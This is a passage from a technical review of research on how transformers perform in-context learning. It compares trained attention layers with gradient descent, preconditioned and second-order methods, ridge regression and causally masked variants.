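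Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that every linear transformer, trained or not, has a linear regression model at every layer, meaning that the query's entry is always −⟨w, x⟩ for some weight vector w computed from the examples. Any evidence that a trained stack performs gradient descent must therefore come from the rule that updates w from layer to layer, not from the presence of such a model.

Training seems to have produced a gradient method in the looped models, though it is faster than plain gradient descent and the researchers formulated it to fit what they saw. The case is weaker for the five-layer model because the best evidence, a match in the weights, is missing.

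### Theorems about deeper stacks

Ahn and colleagues prove weaker results for deeper stacks than the single-layer theorems, which identify the best possible weights. They first restrict the weights so that each layer leaves the inputs unchanged and has one free matrix, A. A stack of L such layers performs exactly L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a separate preconditioner at each step.

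They then assume normally distributed inputs with covariance Σ and task weights with covariance Σ⁻¹, so that directions in which the inputs vary little have large weights and all directions matter equally for the targets. Under these assumptions, the stacks in which every A is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ include points where the gradient of the training loss is as close to zero as one likes. Such a point is essentially a critical point, where training could come to rest. It might be the global optimum, a worse local one or a saddle, and Ahn and colleagues show that the loss can have several critical points. (Strictly, the gradient may never reach zero within this set.)

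A second theorem gives the same kind of guarantee for stacks in which each layer also transforms the inputs by multiplying them by a matrix of the GD++ type. When Σ is the identity, the algorithm is GD++, up to step sizes.

To check whether training reaches these points, Ahn and colleagues trained three layers on five-dimensional tasks in which the input variances differed by a factor of up to 16. The loss fell to almost zero. They measured how far each learned matrix was from a multiple of the identity, before and after correcting for Σ. The corrected distance shrank towards zero but the uncorrected distance did not, so the network had learned preconditioned rather than plain gradient descent. When the layers could also transform the inputs, the later layers took larger steps, as expected once the earlier ones have reduced the curvatures. In both experiments, though, the researchers had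 fixed the other blocks of the weight matrices in advance, so the results don't show whether unrestricted training would have set those blocks to zero.

Looped models are easier to analyse because they have only one set of weights. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, show that the global optimum for a linear layer looped L times implements L steps of preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to Σ⁻¹. They also prove that gradient flow gets close to this optimum when all input variances are equal. The loss is not convex, but they show that its gradient stays large as long as the loss is large, so training can't stall early.

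Their guarantee requires a huge number of examples in each prompt. The condition is

8Ld²/√n ≤ 1/2²ᴸ

where n is the number of examples and d the dimension. For two loops in ten dimensions this means about 655 million examples, and for five loops about 17 trillion. The experiments suggest that the condition is far stricter than necessary, since the learned matrix came close to the predicted one even with fewer examples than dimensions.

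In those experiments, a layer looped L times reached about the same loss as L separate layers. Models trained with two or five loops also kept improving when Gatmiry and colleagues ran them for many more loops, even on inputs with a different covariance. But the single layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained to be applied once diverged when repeated, until they scaled down its updates. Training with several loops seems to favour a step that can be repeated without diverging.

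Like the first theorem of Ahn and colleagues, the result assumes weights that leave the inputs unchanged, which rules out GD++. It therefore shows which preconditioner is best for a looped model of this kind, but it can't explain why the less restricted looped model of von Oswald and colleagues learned to transform its inputs.

Two later works strengthen the theory. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) points out that the loss guaranteed by Gatmiry and colleagues is no better than that of one gradient step. It proves a sharper bound, which shows that two or more loops beat a single layer. *Bypassing the Exponential Dependency* (2024) removes the need for exponentially many examples if the examples are well conditioned. Its error bound shrinks as exp(−T/2κ), where T is the number of loops and κ is the condition number. With κ = 4, every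 eight loops cut the bound by a factor of about 2.7.

Sharing weights can also make the best solver depart slightly from what most people would call gradient descent. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that for two looped layers in two dimensions, the best matrix rotates the gradient slightly as well as rescaling it once prompts have 15 or more examples. The rotation can reduce the error left after two steps. Suppose the curvatures are 1.2 and 0.8 and the learning rate is 1. Each step then overshoots by 20% in one direction and falls 20% short in the other, so two steps leave 4% of the error. If each step also turns the gradient by about 12 degrees, some error moves between the two directions, and all of it cancels after the second step. Separate layers don't need the rotation because they can use two different learning rates.

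### Noisy targets

When the targets are noisy and the noise variance σ² is known, ridge regression multiplies the least-squares weights by roughly n/(n + σ²), where n is the number of examples. For 20 examples, this factor is about 0.95 when σ = 1 and 0.44 when σ = 5.

Vladymyrov and colleagues made the noise level vary from prompt to prompt, so a good solver has to estimate it. They trained linear transformers with one to seven layers on prompts of 20 examples in ten dimensions. GD++ did poorly at every depth, performing about as well as ridge regression that assumes a single noise level for all prompts.

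The unrestricted models did much better. When σ ranged from 0 to a maximum of at least 4, four layers were enough to beat a method that estimates the noise from the examples and then solves the ridge problem exactly. Models with five or more layers matched or beat a tuned version of that method. An iterative version, which uses gradient descent for both parts, needed about 100 steps to match the exact one.

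To explain this, the researchers restricted the weight matrices to be diagonal, which in most cases hardly changed the loss. Each layer then has only four parameters. Two of them are the η and γ of GD++. A third rescales the targets by an amount that depends on the sum of their squares. For these tasks that sum averages about 220 when σ = 1 and about 700 when σ = 5, so it reflects the noise level, and a negative coefficient shrinks the predictions more on noisy prompts. The fourth mixes targets into the inputs, which makes the next gradient step smaller when the examples fit a line badly. The update rule also has a term that resembles momentum, which carries part of the previous step over into the next.

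Vladymyrov and colleagues call the result a complex variant of preconditioned gradient descent. This is accurate, but by this point the term covers many different methods. A single layer can do little besides one gradient step, but a deeper stack has more options, and which of them it uses depends on the training tasks.

### Softmax layers and logistic regression

All of these results leave out the softmax, which is only a hindrance in regression tasks with short prompts. In classification, *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, May 2026) showed that the softmax is exactly what one step of gradient descent requires.

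Each example has an input x and a label y of +1 or −1. Multiply them to get z = yx. A weight vector θ classifies the example correctly if θ·z is positive. Zhang and Cao use the exponential loss, the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ), which they treat as a form of logistic regression. Its gradient is minus the average of exp(−θ·zᵢ) zᵢ. Normalised gradient descent, in the form they use, divides this gradient by the loss, so one step with learning rate α is

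θ ← θ + α Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ, with sᵢ = exp(−θ·zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−θ·zⱼ)

The numbers sᵢ are softmax weights. An attention head computes this step exactly if its query is −θ and its keys and values are the zᵢ.

If z₁ = (1, 0), z₂ = (0, 1) and θ = (1, 0), then θ classifies the first example correctly and is undecided about the second. The softmax weights are 0.27 and 0.73, with more weight on the second example because θ handles it worse. With α = 1, the new θ is (1.27, 0.73). As layers are added, θ turns towards the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin, and the error remaining with L layers shrinks in proportion to 1/L. Plain gradient descent approaches this direction far more slowly because its steps become tiny as the loss falls.

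In the regression construction, the network rewrites the targets and never stores the weights. Zhang and Cao instead add a token that holds the weight vector θ, which each layer updates explicitly. Their network outputs θ rather than a query's label.

Zhang and Cao first trained a single layer to imitate one step of *plain* gradient descent, and proved that it learns a normalised step. They take this as a sign that transformers can discover algorithms other than the one they are trained to imitate. A simpler explanation is that the layer learned the closest step it could express. It can't take a plain step, because a softmax always divides by its total. But with many examples, the loss at a random starting point is nearly the same for every prompt, so the division does little more than change the learning rate. The learning rate that Zhang and Cao derive for the layer almost exactly makes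 up for this change.

When this trained layer was applied repeatedly, its outputs stayed very close to the steps of normalised gradient descent and beat plain gradient descent, including on input distributions not used in training.

Zhang and Cao also trained looped models of 5, 10 and 20 layers from scratch, on prompts of 60 examples in 20 dimensions. The only training signal was the direction of the true weight vector, which doesn't involve gradient descent. Deeper models learned faster and reached a lower loss. Plots of the 20-layer model's learned matrices show the block pattern of the construction.

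This is the most direct evidence so far that training a deep softmax model end to end can produce a gradient method, but it relies on comparing plots of the matrices by eye, which is less precise than the averaging test that von Oswald and colleagues used. Zhang and Cao also have no theorem for this kind of training. The set-up helps the network a good deal, because it has only one layer's weights to learn however deep the model is, the labels are already multiplied into the inputs, and the prompt includes a place to store θ.

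## Full transformers on regression, read layer by layer

The transformers that match gradient descent most closely are simplified ones. A standard transformer has softmax attention with several heads, an MLP in every block, and layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a fixed mean and spread. It also usually takes each example's input and target as two separate tokens. When such a network is trained on linear regression, one layer no longer corresponds to one step of gradient descent. Some layers make as much progress as hundreds of steps, so they can't be doing plain gradient descent.

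### Two algorithms that a transformer can represent

*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) proves that a standard transformer can carry out two algorithms for linear regression. Both proofs use four operations that a single layer can each perform: copying numbers from one token to a later one, multiplying, dividing, and applying a fixed linear map.

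One of the algorithms is gradient descent. A step on a single example takes a chain of nine operations, so it needs nine layers if every operation has its own. (The linear attention layer of von Oswald and colleagues takes a step on all the examples at once.)

The other algorithm is ridge regression, which needs the inverse of XXᵀ + rI, where X again holds the example inputs and r is the strength of the penalty. XXᵀ is a sum of terms xᵢxᵢᵀ, one per example, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse when one such term joins a matrix A whose inverse is already known:

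(A + xxᵀ)⁻¹ = A⁻¹ − A⁻¹xxᵀA⁻¹ / (1 + xᵀA⁻¹x)

The calculation starts from A = rI, whose inverse is I/r, and goes through the examples one at a time. Each update takes some multiplications and one division by a scalar. The network has to keep a whole matrix in its activations, so the length of the token vectors must grow with d², where d is the input dimension. Gradient descent only needs a length proportional to d.

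### The best match changes with depth

To find out what training produces, Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers of various sizes for 500,000 steps on prompts of 40 input-target pairs. They drew the inputs and task weights from standard normal distributions. The best model for the main experiments had 16 layers.

They measured agreement with textbook algorithms in two ways. The first was the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and the algorithm's. For the second, they gave the transformer many queries with the same examples, fitted a linear model to its answers, and compared the fitted weights with the algorithm's.

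On noiseless eight-dimensional tasks, the 16-layer model agreed closely with ordinary least squares for almost any number of examples. Nearest-neighbour methods, a single step of gradient descent, and one pass of updates over the examples all fitted worse. With fewer than eight examples, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the transformer's answers matched the predictions of the shortest one, which least squares also chooses by convention. This choice minimises the expected error when the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero. When the researchers added noise with variance σ² to the targets and drew the weights with variance τ², the best match was ridge regression with penalty r = σ²/τ², which again has the lowest expected error.

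One-layer models were closest to a single gradient step, but the fit was poor. Models with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. Longer token vectors produced a similar shift. Behaviour close to ridge regression appeared at a length of 16 for eight-dimensional tasks and 32 for 16-dimensional ones, far below the d² used in the construction.

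The one-layer models probably fit poorly because a single attention layer has no easy way to pair each input with its target. A gradient step needs the products yᵢxᵢ, but here yᵢ and xᵢ are in different tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention network on separate tokens and found that it matched one step of gradient descent, not two. Just before its loss fell to that level, the first layer's output for each token came to depend strongly on the next token. They concluded that the first layer copies each target next to its input and the second takes the step. Training took about ten times as long as with ready-made pairs, and it only worked with a softmax in the first layer.

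The shift from ridge regression to least squares is consistent with gradient descent. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, k gradient steps from zero with learning rate η recover the fraction 1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the least-squares weight. Ridge regression with penalty r recovers λ/(λ + r). Both fractions are near 1 where the curvature is high and small where it is low, and with more steps gradient descent converges to the least-squares solution with the smallest norm. If deeper networks took more gradient steps, they would therefore shift from ridge regression to least squares in much the same way. Akyürek and colleagues compared their models with only one step of gradient descent.

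They also froze a trained model and trained small networks, called probes, to recover two quantities from its activations on four-dimensional tasks. The probes could recover the sum of yᵢxᵢ starting around layer 7 and the least-squares weights starting around layer 12. They recovered the sum much less well from a control model trained on tasks that all had the same weights, so the network seems to compute it only when it has to learn from the examples. But gradient descent, ridge regression and most other methods for this problem start from that sum, so we can't tell which method the network uses from the order in which the two quantities appear.

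### Newton's method

A better test is how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer. Fu, Chen and colleagues made this comparison in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*. Their alternative to gradient descent is the iterative Newton's method, which solves least squares by approximating the inverse of S = XXᵀ. It starts with a rough guess M₀ and improves it without any division:

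M₀ = αS

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ

wₖ = Mₖ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ

The number α is a small constant computed from S, and wₖ is the weight vector after k iterations.

In a direction with curvature λ, the matrix M acts as a single number m, which should end up at 1/λ. The fraction of the weight still missing is 1 − λm. After one more iteration it is

1 − λ(2m − λm²) = (1 − λm)²

so each iteration squares the missing fraction. If 0.9 of the weight is missing at the start, the next values are 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19, 0.034 and 0.0012. Gradient descent with a fixed learning rate multiplies the missing fraction by the same factor every time: 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and so on. It gets down to 0.0012 only at step 64.

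More generally, if M₀ is η times the identity, then k Newton iterations give exactly the same weights as 2ᵏ gradient steps with learning rate η. (Fu and colleagues start from αS, so the correspondence is only approximate in their experiments.) The two methods therefore produce very similar intermediate predictions and differ mainly in how quickly they reach them.

### Matching layers to iterations

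Fu and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 12 layers, eight heads per layer, softmax attention and a causal mask, which hides later tokens. Each task had 20 dimensions and up to 40 noiseless examples.

A transformer's final linear map, the readout, turns the last layer's vector into a prediction, but it doesn't work on earlier layers. The researchers therefore froze the network and trained a new readout for each layer. The predictions from these readouts improved steadily with depth.

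For each layer, they then looked for the number of Newton iterations, or of gradient steps, whose results were most similar to the layer's. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two methods' lists of prediction errors, recorded after each of 1 to 40 examples. Comparing fitted weights instead gave the same trends.

From layer 3 to layer 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more iterations of Newton's method. After that, both the transformer and Newton's method had converged to the least-squares solution, so their agreement in the last layers is little evidence of which algorithm the transformer uses. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match each layer grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps.

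That curve is the main evidence against plain gradient descent. If every layer took a fixed number of gradient steps, the number of steps needed to match each layer would grow linearly with depth, because layer 9 has no more computing power than layer 3. Each Newton iteration doubles the equivalent number of gradient steps, so at three iterations per layer, each layer would multiply that number by about eight, which it can't do by taking the steps one after another.

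Fu and colleagues made the problem harder by giving half of the input directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, with a new random rotation for every prompt. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the 12-layer transformer still closely matched Newton's method with 21 iterations, the same number as before. The rotation makes a fixed preconditioner useless, because no direction is steeper than any other on average across prompts. The network therefore has to estimate the curvature from the examples in each prompt.

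The researchers ran the same comparison on an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads the examples one by one into a limited memory. It behaved more like online gradient descent, which makes one update per example, than like Newton's method. Its predictions didn't improve from layer to layer, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. Five iterations of Newton's method gave about the same error as the LSTM but fitted early and recent examples equally well.

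### A second-order method or a better gradient descent?

Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, not Newton's method in particular. BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, matched the layers just as well.

They also prove that a transformer can run k Newton iterations with k + 8 layers, of which three set up the calculation and five read out the answer. The proof replaces the softmax with a simpler function and drops the causal mask. By this count, 21 iterations would take 29 layers, but the trained model has only 12. The theorem shows that the architecture can run Newton's method, but the trained network must either do something else or run it in fewer layers.

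An obvious reply is that a better form of gradient descent might fit as well as Newton's method. Whether it does depends on the form:

- Preconditioning with a fixed matrix can speed up gradient descent, but each step still removes a constant fraction of the error. The transformer's convergence speeds up as it approaches the answer.
- Methods that reuse earlier gradients need fewer steps on badly conditioned problems. Fu and colleagues tested two of them, conjugate gradient and a limited-memory version of BFGS, and both converged more slowly than the transformer.
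- GD++ recomputes its correction from the prompt at every layer, and Vladymyrov and colleagues showed that it can converge at a second-order rate.

Fu and colleagues count the GD++ result as support for their claim, because GD++ gets its speed by implicitly approximating the inverse. Defenders of the gradient-descent explanation could equally count it as support for theirs. The disagreement is then mostly about what to call an algorithm that follows gradients and corrects them with curvature computed from the prompt. Both sides can accept that one layer isn't one step of plain gradient descent.

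The evidence for any specific second-order method is weaker than the evidence against plain gradient descent. It shows only that the transformer's outputs resemble the method's, whereas for a single linear layer von Oswald and colleagues could compare the weights themselves. The retrained readouts could also mislead, because each is trained to predict as well as possible from its layer and may produce a prediction that the network itself never forms at that depth.

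### What softmax, normalisation and MLPs change

Several experiments add the missing parts to small models one at a time. The softmax mainly adds an unwanted constant, which a second head can cancel, as von Oswald and colleagues found for a single layer. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) confirms this with a detailed analysis of training. Starting from random weights, multi-head softmax attention learned diagonal key-query matrices and output weights that summed to zero across heads. With these weights, it approximates a gradient step without the constant.

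Layer normalisation is harder to fix. When von Oswald and colleagues placed it before a linear attention layer, both the loss and the alignment with gradient descent got worse, and extra heads didn't help much. They suggest that it destroys information about the inputs and targets. For example, normalisation makes the queries x and 2x identical, so one attention layer gives the same prediction for both, although the correct answers differ by a factor of two. With two layers and the normalisation between them, the alignment was high, but the loss was still worse than with two gradient steps.

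If an MLP first transforms the inputs, the attention layer can take a gradient step for a linear model of the transformed inputs, which lets it learn functions that are nonlinear in the original ones. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves with random amplitude and phase, with ten points per prompt. They trained all the weights of one network, but fixed the attention weights of another to the gradient-descent construction and trained only the rest. The two trained networks had nearly the same initial guess and nearly the same curve after the update. However, both started from the same random MLP weights and had a single layer of linear attention, so the first network had few opportunities to find a different solution.

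### Softmax attention as a kernel method

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) worked out another interpretation of softmax attention, for a single layer doing classification. In their tasks, each class has a hidden direction, and every point belongs to the class whose direction is nearest. The prompt contains labelled points, for example 100 from five classes.

The linear case comes first. A linear classifier with zero weights gives each of C classes the probability 1/C. The error signal of an example is therefore its label vector (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others) minus 1/C. The 1/C adds the same amount to every class's score, and the softmax that turns scores into probabilities ignores such a shift. After one gradient step, the scores for a query x are then proportional to

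Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀx)

which is linear attention with the labels as values.

If all the inputs have length one, the exponential in softmax attention, exp(xᵢᵀx/σ²), equals the Gaussian (RBF) kernel exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/2σ²) up to a constant factor. This kernel is a measure of similarity that decreases with distance. Using it in place of the dot product gives a gradient step for a much more flexible classifier. Softmax attention also divides by the total similarity, which Dragutinović and colleagues interpret as a learning rate that adapts to the context.

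Trained linear and softmax layers both came close to the corresponding gradient step. The softmax layer did better in difficult settings, but only with both the kernel's shape and the adaptive rate.

With an adaptive rate, however, this is gradient descent only in a loose sense. The rate is smaller for a query with many nearby examples than for an isolated one, so each query gets its own update. Kernel smoothing is at least as natural a description of this layer, and it also describes a single linear step from zero.

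### Linear and softmax attention on different tasks

Linear attention matches gradient descent more closely than softmax attention does. *Simplicity Bias in Attention* (Pari, Duggal and colleagues, 2026) found that linear attention does better than softmax attention on in-context regression but worse on retrieval, where the model has to look up one stored item.

Retrieval is difficult for linear attention because its weights grow only in proportion to the dot products. Suppose the right key has a dot product of 3 with the query and ten other keys have 1 each. Linear attention gives the right item 3/13 of the total weight, or 23%, and multiplying all the scores by three doesn't change that share. Softmax attention gives it 42%, which rises to 98% when the scores are tripled. *Statistical Advantage of SoftMax Attention* (Duranthon et al., 2026) proves that softmax attention can reach the lowest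 possible error on a regression task in which only one location in the prompt matters, while linear attention can't.

Pari and colleagues also trained a more general form of attention that computes its weights with a learnable polynomial, which includes linear attention and can approximate softmax attention. When initialized as linear attention, it came close to the better of the two on both tasks. It did worse on regression when initialized to approximate softmax attention, although it could express the same functions. So a softmax model may fail to match gradient descent because of where its training starts, even if it could represent the gradient step.

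Language models have to do both kinds of task, but the regression experiments test only the kind that suits linear attention.

### What else extra layers can do

Depth may serve purposes other than repeating gradient steps. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) treats each layer as a round of measurements. In each round, the network gathers a limited amount of information from the examples, and what it gathers can depend on the results of earlier rounds. The paper compares a deep network with a single layer that can gather the same total amount of information.

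Depth doesn't help when the task weights come from a normal distribution, because the result of one measurement doesn't change which measurement would be most useful next. The network can therefore take all the measurements at once with no loss.

Raj and Reddy then designed tasks with a tree structure. Each branching point of a binary tree stands for one coordinate of the weight vector, and only the coordinates on a single path from the root to a leaf matter. A tree with ten levels has 1,023 coordinates, but a network that follows the path needs to measure only ten of them, one per layer. In a single layer, the measurements are fixed before the path is known. Trained linear attention transformers with MLPs behaved as the theory predicts. Altering the keys in the middle of the network confirmed that its interim summary of the task determines what the later layers gather. The MLPs select which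 information to pass on, a quite different role from the one they had in the sine-wave experiment.

Fu and colleagues' transformer clearly benefits from depth on tasks with normally distributed weights. Raj and Reddy's result for such weights seems to conflict with this because they assume infinitely many examples, with equal variance in all directions, so there is no uneven curvature to correct. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the curvature is uneven and differs from prompt to prompt, and the network needs several layers to correct it.

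### Least squares by direct calculation

A transformer might also skip the iterations and use the formula for the answer. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, studied the simplest case, fitting a straight line to points with a single input. The least-squares prediction for a query u is

ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(u − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the inputs and targets, V is the variance of the inputs, and C is their covariance with the targets.

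Linear attention can easily compute sums and products, but the formula also requires division by V. Hagiwara's construction uses layer normalisation for this, following an idea from Akyürek and colleagues. The first of its two layers subtracts the averages. The second produces the vector (V, ε, −ε, −V), where ε is very small and contains C times the centred input. This vector has mean zero and standard deviation almost exactly V/√2. Normalising divides each entry by this standard deviation, so ε becomes √2·ε/V, or about 0.007 for V = 2 and ε = 0.01. The construction needs only two heads per layer and token vectors of length four, but it assumes that the prompt has many examples.

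Hagiwara then trained a network with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights towards zero, and found that the network mainly used this direct calculation rather than gradient steps. Layer normalisation makes this calculation possible, although it worsened the match with gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' experiments.

The set-up favoured the direct formula because the training targets were the least-squares predictions themselves and, with one input, the matrix inverse is a single division. In 20 dimensions the calculation would be much longer, and the experiment gives no reason to think that a network would learn it. It does show that a network trained on regression can learn a method other than gradient descent, even when its attention is linear.

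### Simulating the training of a deep network

The regression algorithms so far all fit a linear model, either to the raw inputs or to transformed ones. In *In-Context Deep Learning via Transformer Models*, Wu, Su and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer could train a whole deep network in its forward pass. They constructed a transformer with (2N + 4)L layers that simulates L gradient steps on an N-layer network to any desired accuracy. Ten steps on a three-layer network take 100 layers, slightly more than the 96 in GPT-3. Even in this construction, each of those steps takes ten layers rather than one, because the transformer has to run the simulated network forwards and then pass the errors back through it.

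In *Chain-of-Thought Gradient Descent*, Chen, Ganti and colleagues apply a single layer repeatedly. The model writes its intermediate results into the sequence, so the number of gradient descent steps no longer depends on its depth. Within one forward pass, taking more steps or simulating a larger network still requires a deeper or wider transformer.

In both cases the researchers chose the weights by hand, so the results are about what a transformer can represent, not about what it learns in training.

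## Transformers trained to predict the next element of a sequence

The networks that match gradient descent most closely receive each example's input and target together in one token, and their examples can all attend to each other. In a language model, the input and target arrive in separate tokens, and a causal mask keeps each token from attending to later ones. Because the tokens are separate, the network has to use a layer for preparation, and the mask can make a stack of gradient steps converge to a different answer.

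### Copying before learning

Von Oswald and colleagues constructed weights that let a single attention head pair inputs with targets stored in separate tokens. Every token has a positional encoding, a vector that marks its place in the sequence. The head uses the encoding of the next position as its query and each token's own encoding as the key, so the dot product is 1 for the next token and 0 for all others. It then copies the target from the next token and places it beside the input. With a softmax, the copy is nearly exact only if the matching score is large. Among 20 tokens, if the other scores are 0, a score of 1 gives the next token 13% of the weight, and a score of 10 gives it 99.9%.

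The trained two-layer network matched only one step of gradient descent. Just before the loss fell, its first layer became sensitive to the next token but not to the others. This timing suggests that the second layer could perform the gradient step only after the first had learned to assemble the pairs. The timing is weaker evidence than the match between weights for a single layer, because two events can coincide for other reasons.

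We therefore can't infer the number of gradient steps from the number of layers. Some layers only prepare the data, and others, as in GD++, both take a step and improve the conditioning.

The copying head also attends to later tokens, which a causal mask forbids. In a language model, information must be copied from the earlier token to the later one, so each pair becomes available only at its target's position.

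### Gradient descent behind a causal mask

The mask also interferes with the gradient steps. *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning* (Ding, Levinboim and colleagues, 2023) studies two versions of a model that stacks the one-step construction, with each pair in one token. In the first, all the examples can attend to each other. In the second, each example can attend only to itself and earlier ones. In both, the query can attend to every example.

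With full attention, the layers carry out ordinary gradient descent and approach the least-squares solution. With the mask, each position j has its own weights wⱼ, and a layer changes them to

wⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ≤ⱼ (yᵢ − wᵢxᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The error of example i depends on wᵢ, the weights at that example's own position, which reflect only the examples up to i. Later positions use this error unchanged. This makes no difference in the first layer, because all the weights start at zero and the errors equal the targets. From the second layer on, the update is no longer a gradient step on all the examples.

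Ding and colleagues proved that, as layers are added, the weights at successive positions approach those of online gradient descent:

wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ + (yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼxⱼ₊₁) xⱼ₊₁ᵀ / ‖xⱼ₊₁‖²

Each update is just large enough to fit the newest example exactly, and it can spoil the fit to earlier ones. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) with targets 2 and 3, which the weights (2, 1) fit exactly. The first example alone gives the weights (2, 0). These predict 2 for the second input, an error of 1, and the correction leads to (2.5, 0.5). The second example now fits but the first no longer does, and the prediction for the query (1, 2) is 3.5 instead of 4. With the examples in the opposite order it is 5. (Language models are also sensitive to the order of examples.)

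Ding and colleagues ran full and masked attention on 40 noiseless examples in 16 dimensions. The error on the query kept falling with full attention but levelled off above 0.1 with the mask. The errors on the examples themselves fell towards zero in both versions, because the masked weights at each position fit that position's own example.

The masked version improves slowly as examples are added. If the inputs average to zero, each example removes about a sixteenth of the remaining squared error in the weights, so about 8% is left after 40 examples. Least squares finds the exact weights from 16. In Ding and colleagues' tests, convergence was even slower when the inputs had a non-zero mean. When the targets are noisy, the weights never converge, because every update fits the newest example exactly, including its noise.

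This result concerns one particular construction, and a causal network with other weights can do better. Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on the same kind of task. With separate weights in each layer, the error was 0.016 with a causal mask and 0.0025 with full attention. Even the masked error was well below the level at which the construction stopped improving. When all 24 layers shared their weights, which is closer to the construction, the errors were 0.19 with the mask and 0.0086 without it.

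Fu and colleagues' 12-layer transformer also had a causal mask, yet it converged to least squares. Hagiwara (2026) showed in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* that the direct calculation for fitting a straight line also works with causally masked linear attention.

Ding and colleagues also pretrained and fine-tuned T5 language models of three sizes with each kind of attention, then tested them on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with five solved questions in the prompt. The largest model scored 39.5% with full attention within the prompt and 30.5% with the mask, while the smallest models differed by less than one point. The theory predicts an advantage for full attention, but full attention also lets a model read each question in both directions, which could help even if attention doesn't perform gradient descent.

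### Learning the rule behind a sequence

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained causally masked transformers to predict every next element of a sequence, as language models do, but with vectors of numbers instead of words. In the simplest case, a linear dynamical system generates the sequence:

sₜ₊₁ = Wsₜ + noise

W is a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Each sequence has a new W, so the network can't memorise it and has to estimate it from the elements so far. Most sequences had 50 elements with ten dimensions each. Every pair of neighbouring elements is a regression example with input sₜ and target sₜ₊₁, so most elements are first a target and then an input.

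Suppose W rotates vectors by 90 degrees and the sequence begins (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0). There are two pairs so far. One gradient step from zero, with a learning rate of 1, multiplies each target by the dot product of its input with the current element and adds the results:

(0, 1)·(−1) + (−1, 0)·0 = (0, −1)

This is the correct next element. Two elements later the sequence is back at (1, 0), and the same calculation gives (0, 2), twice the correct answer, because more pairs have accumulated. A linear attention layer has the same learning rate at every position, so the trained rate has to be a compromise between positions.

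The researchers' hypothesis is that training produces a "mesa-optimizer", an optimization procedure inside the network that nobody programmed. They propose that the first layer binds neighbouring elements into pairs and the later layers learn from the pairs. To avoid the problem with the causal mask, the later layers don't take one gradient step each. Instead, they gradually transform the current element into

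(SSᵀ + rI)⁻¹sₜ

where S holds the earlier inputs as columns and r is the ridge penalty. A single gradient step from zero, applied to this transformed element, then gives the ridge regression prediction.

The layers compute the inverse by summing a series. In a direction where the matrix in brackets has the value c, the series is 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …, which approaches 1/c if c is between 0 and 2. For c = 0.5, the successive sums are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. The researchers used a faster version of this series. The mask causes no problem here because only the current element changes from layer to layer. The keys and values remain the original data, so no position depends on errors that an earlier position computed from too few examples. A network that works this way takes only one gradient step, however many layers it has.

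### What the trained networks do

The researchers first studied networks with only linear attention and gave them pairs that were already assembled. A single layer again matched one step of gradient descent almost exactly.

For the six-layer network, they found a compressed formula that uses 16 numbers per attention head in each layer instead of 3,200. Averaging the formula's weights with the trained ones barely changed the loss. But they found the formula hard to interpret and couldn't match it exactly to their construction, so the evidence linking the network to the proposed algorithm is indirect. The main evidence is that six steps of the algorithm, with settings tuned for accuracy and not to imitate the network, had almost the same error as the network at every context length.

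They then trained standard transformers with seven layers, softmax attention, MLPs and layer normalisation, and gave them single elements instead of pairs. Some heads in the first layer attended almost entirely to the current or the previous element, regardless of content. A linear probe on this layer's output at position 50 could recover element 49 almost perfectly, but the error rose quickly for earlier elements.

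In another task, each observation the network received contained only five numbers, computed from a hidden state of 15. Predicting the next observation therefore requires at least three consecutive observations (3 × 5 = 15). Probes could recover the previous four observations, so the copying had extended to suit the task.

To study the later layers, the researchers trained one set of probes to recover the next element and another to recover the transformed element (SSᵀ + rI)⁻¹sₜ. Both sets became more accurate with depth and context length. The first result is weak evidence for any particular algorithm, because any network that predicts well must get closer to the answer through its layers. The second is more specific, although other ways of computing least squares, including Newton's method, could also produce the transformed element.

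A control experiment shows that the probes don't succeed automatically. When every sequence had the same W, the network could store W in its weights. The probes for the transformed element then did worse and hardly improved with depth. Even one layer did far better than a gradient step.

The researchers also replaced one softmax layer at a time with a linear layer trained to imitate it. When the elements had enough dimensions, replacing any layer except the first hardly changed the loss. This supports the proposal that the first layer copies and the later layers learn, and that only the copying needs a sharp softmax.

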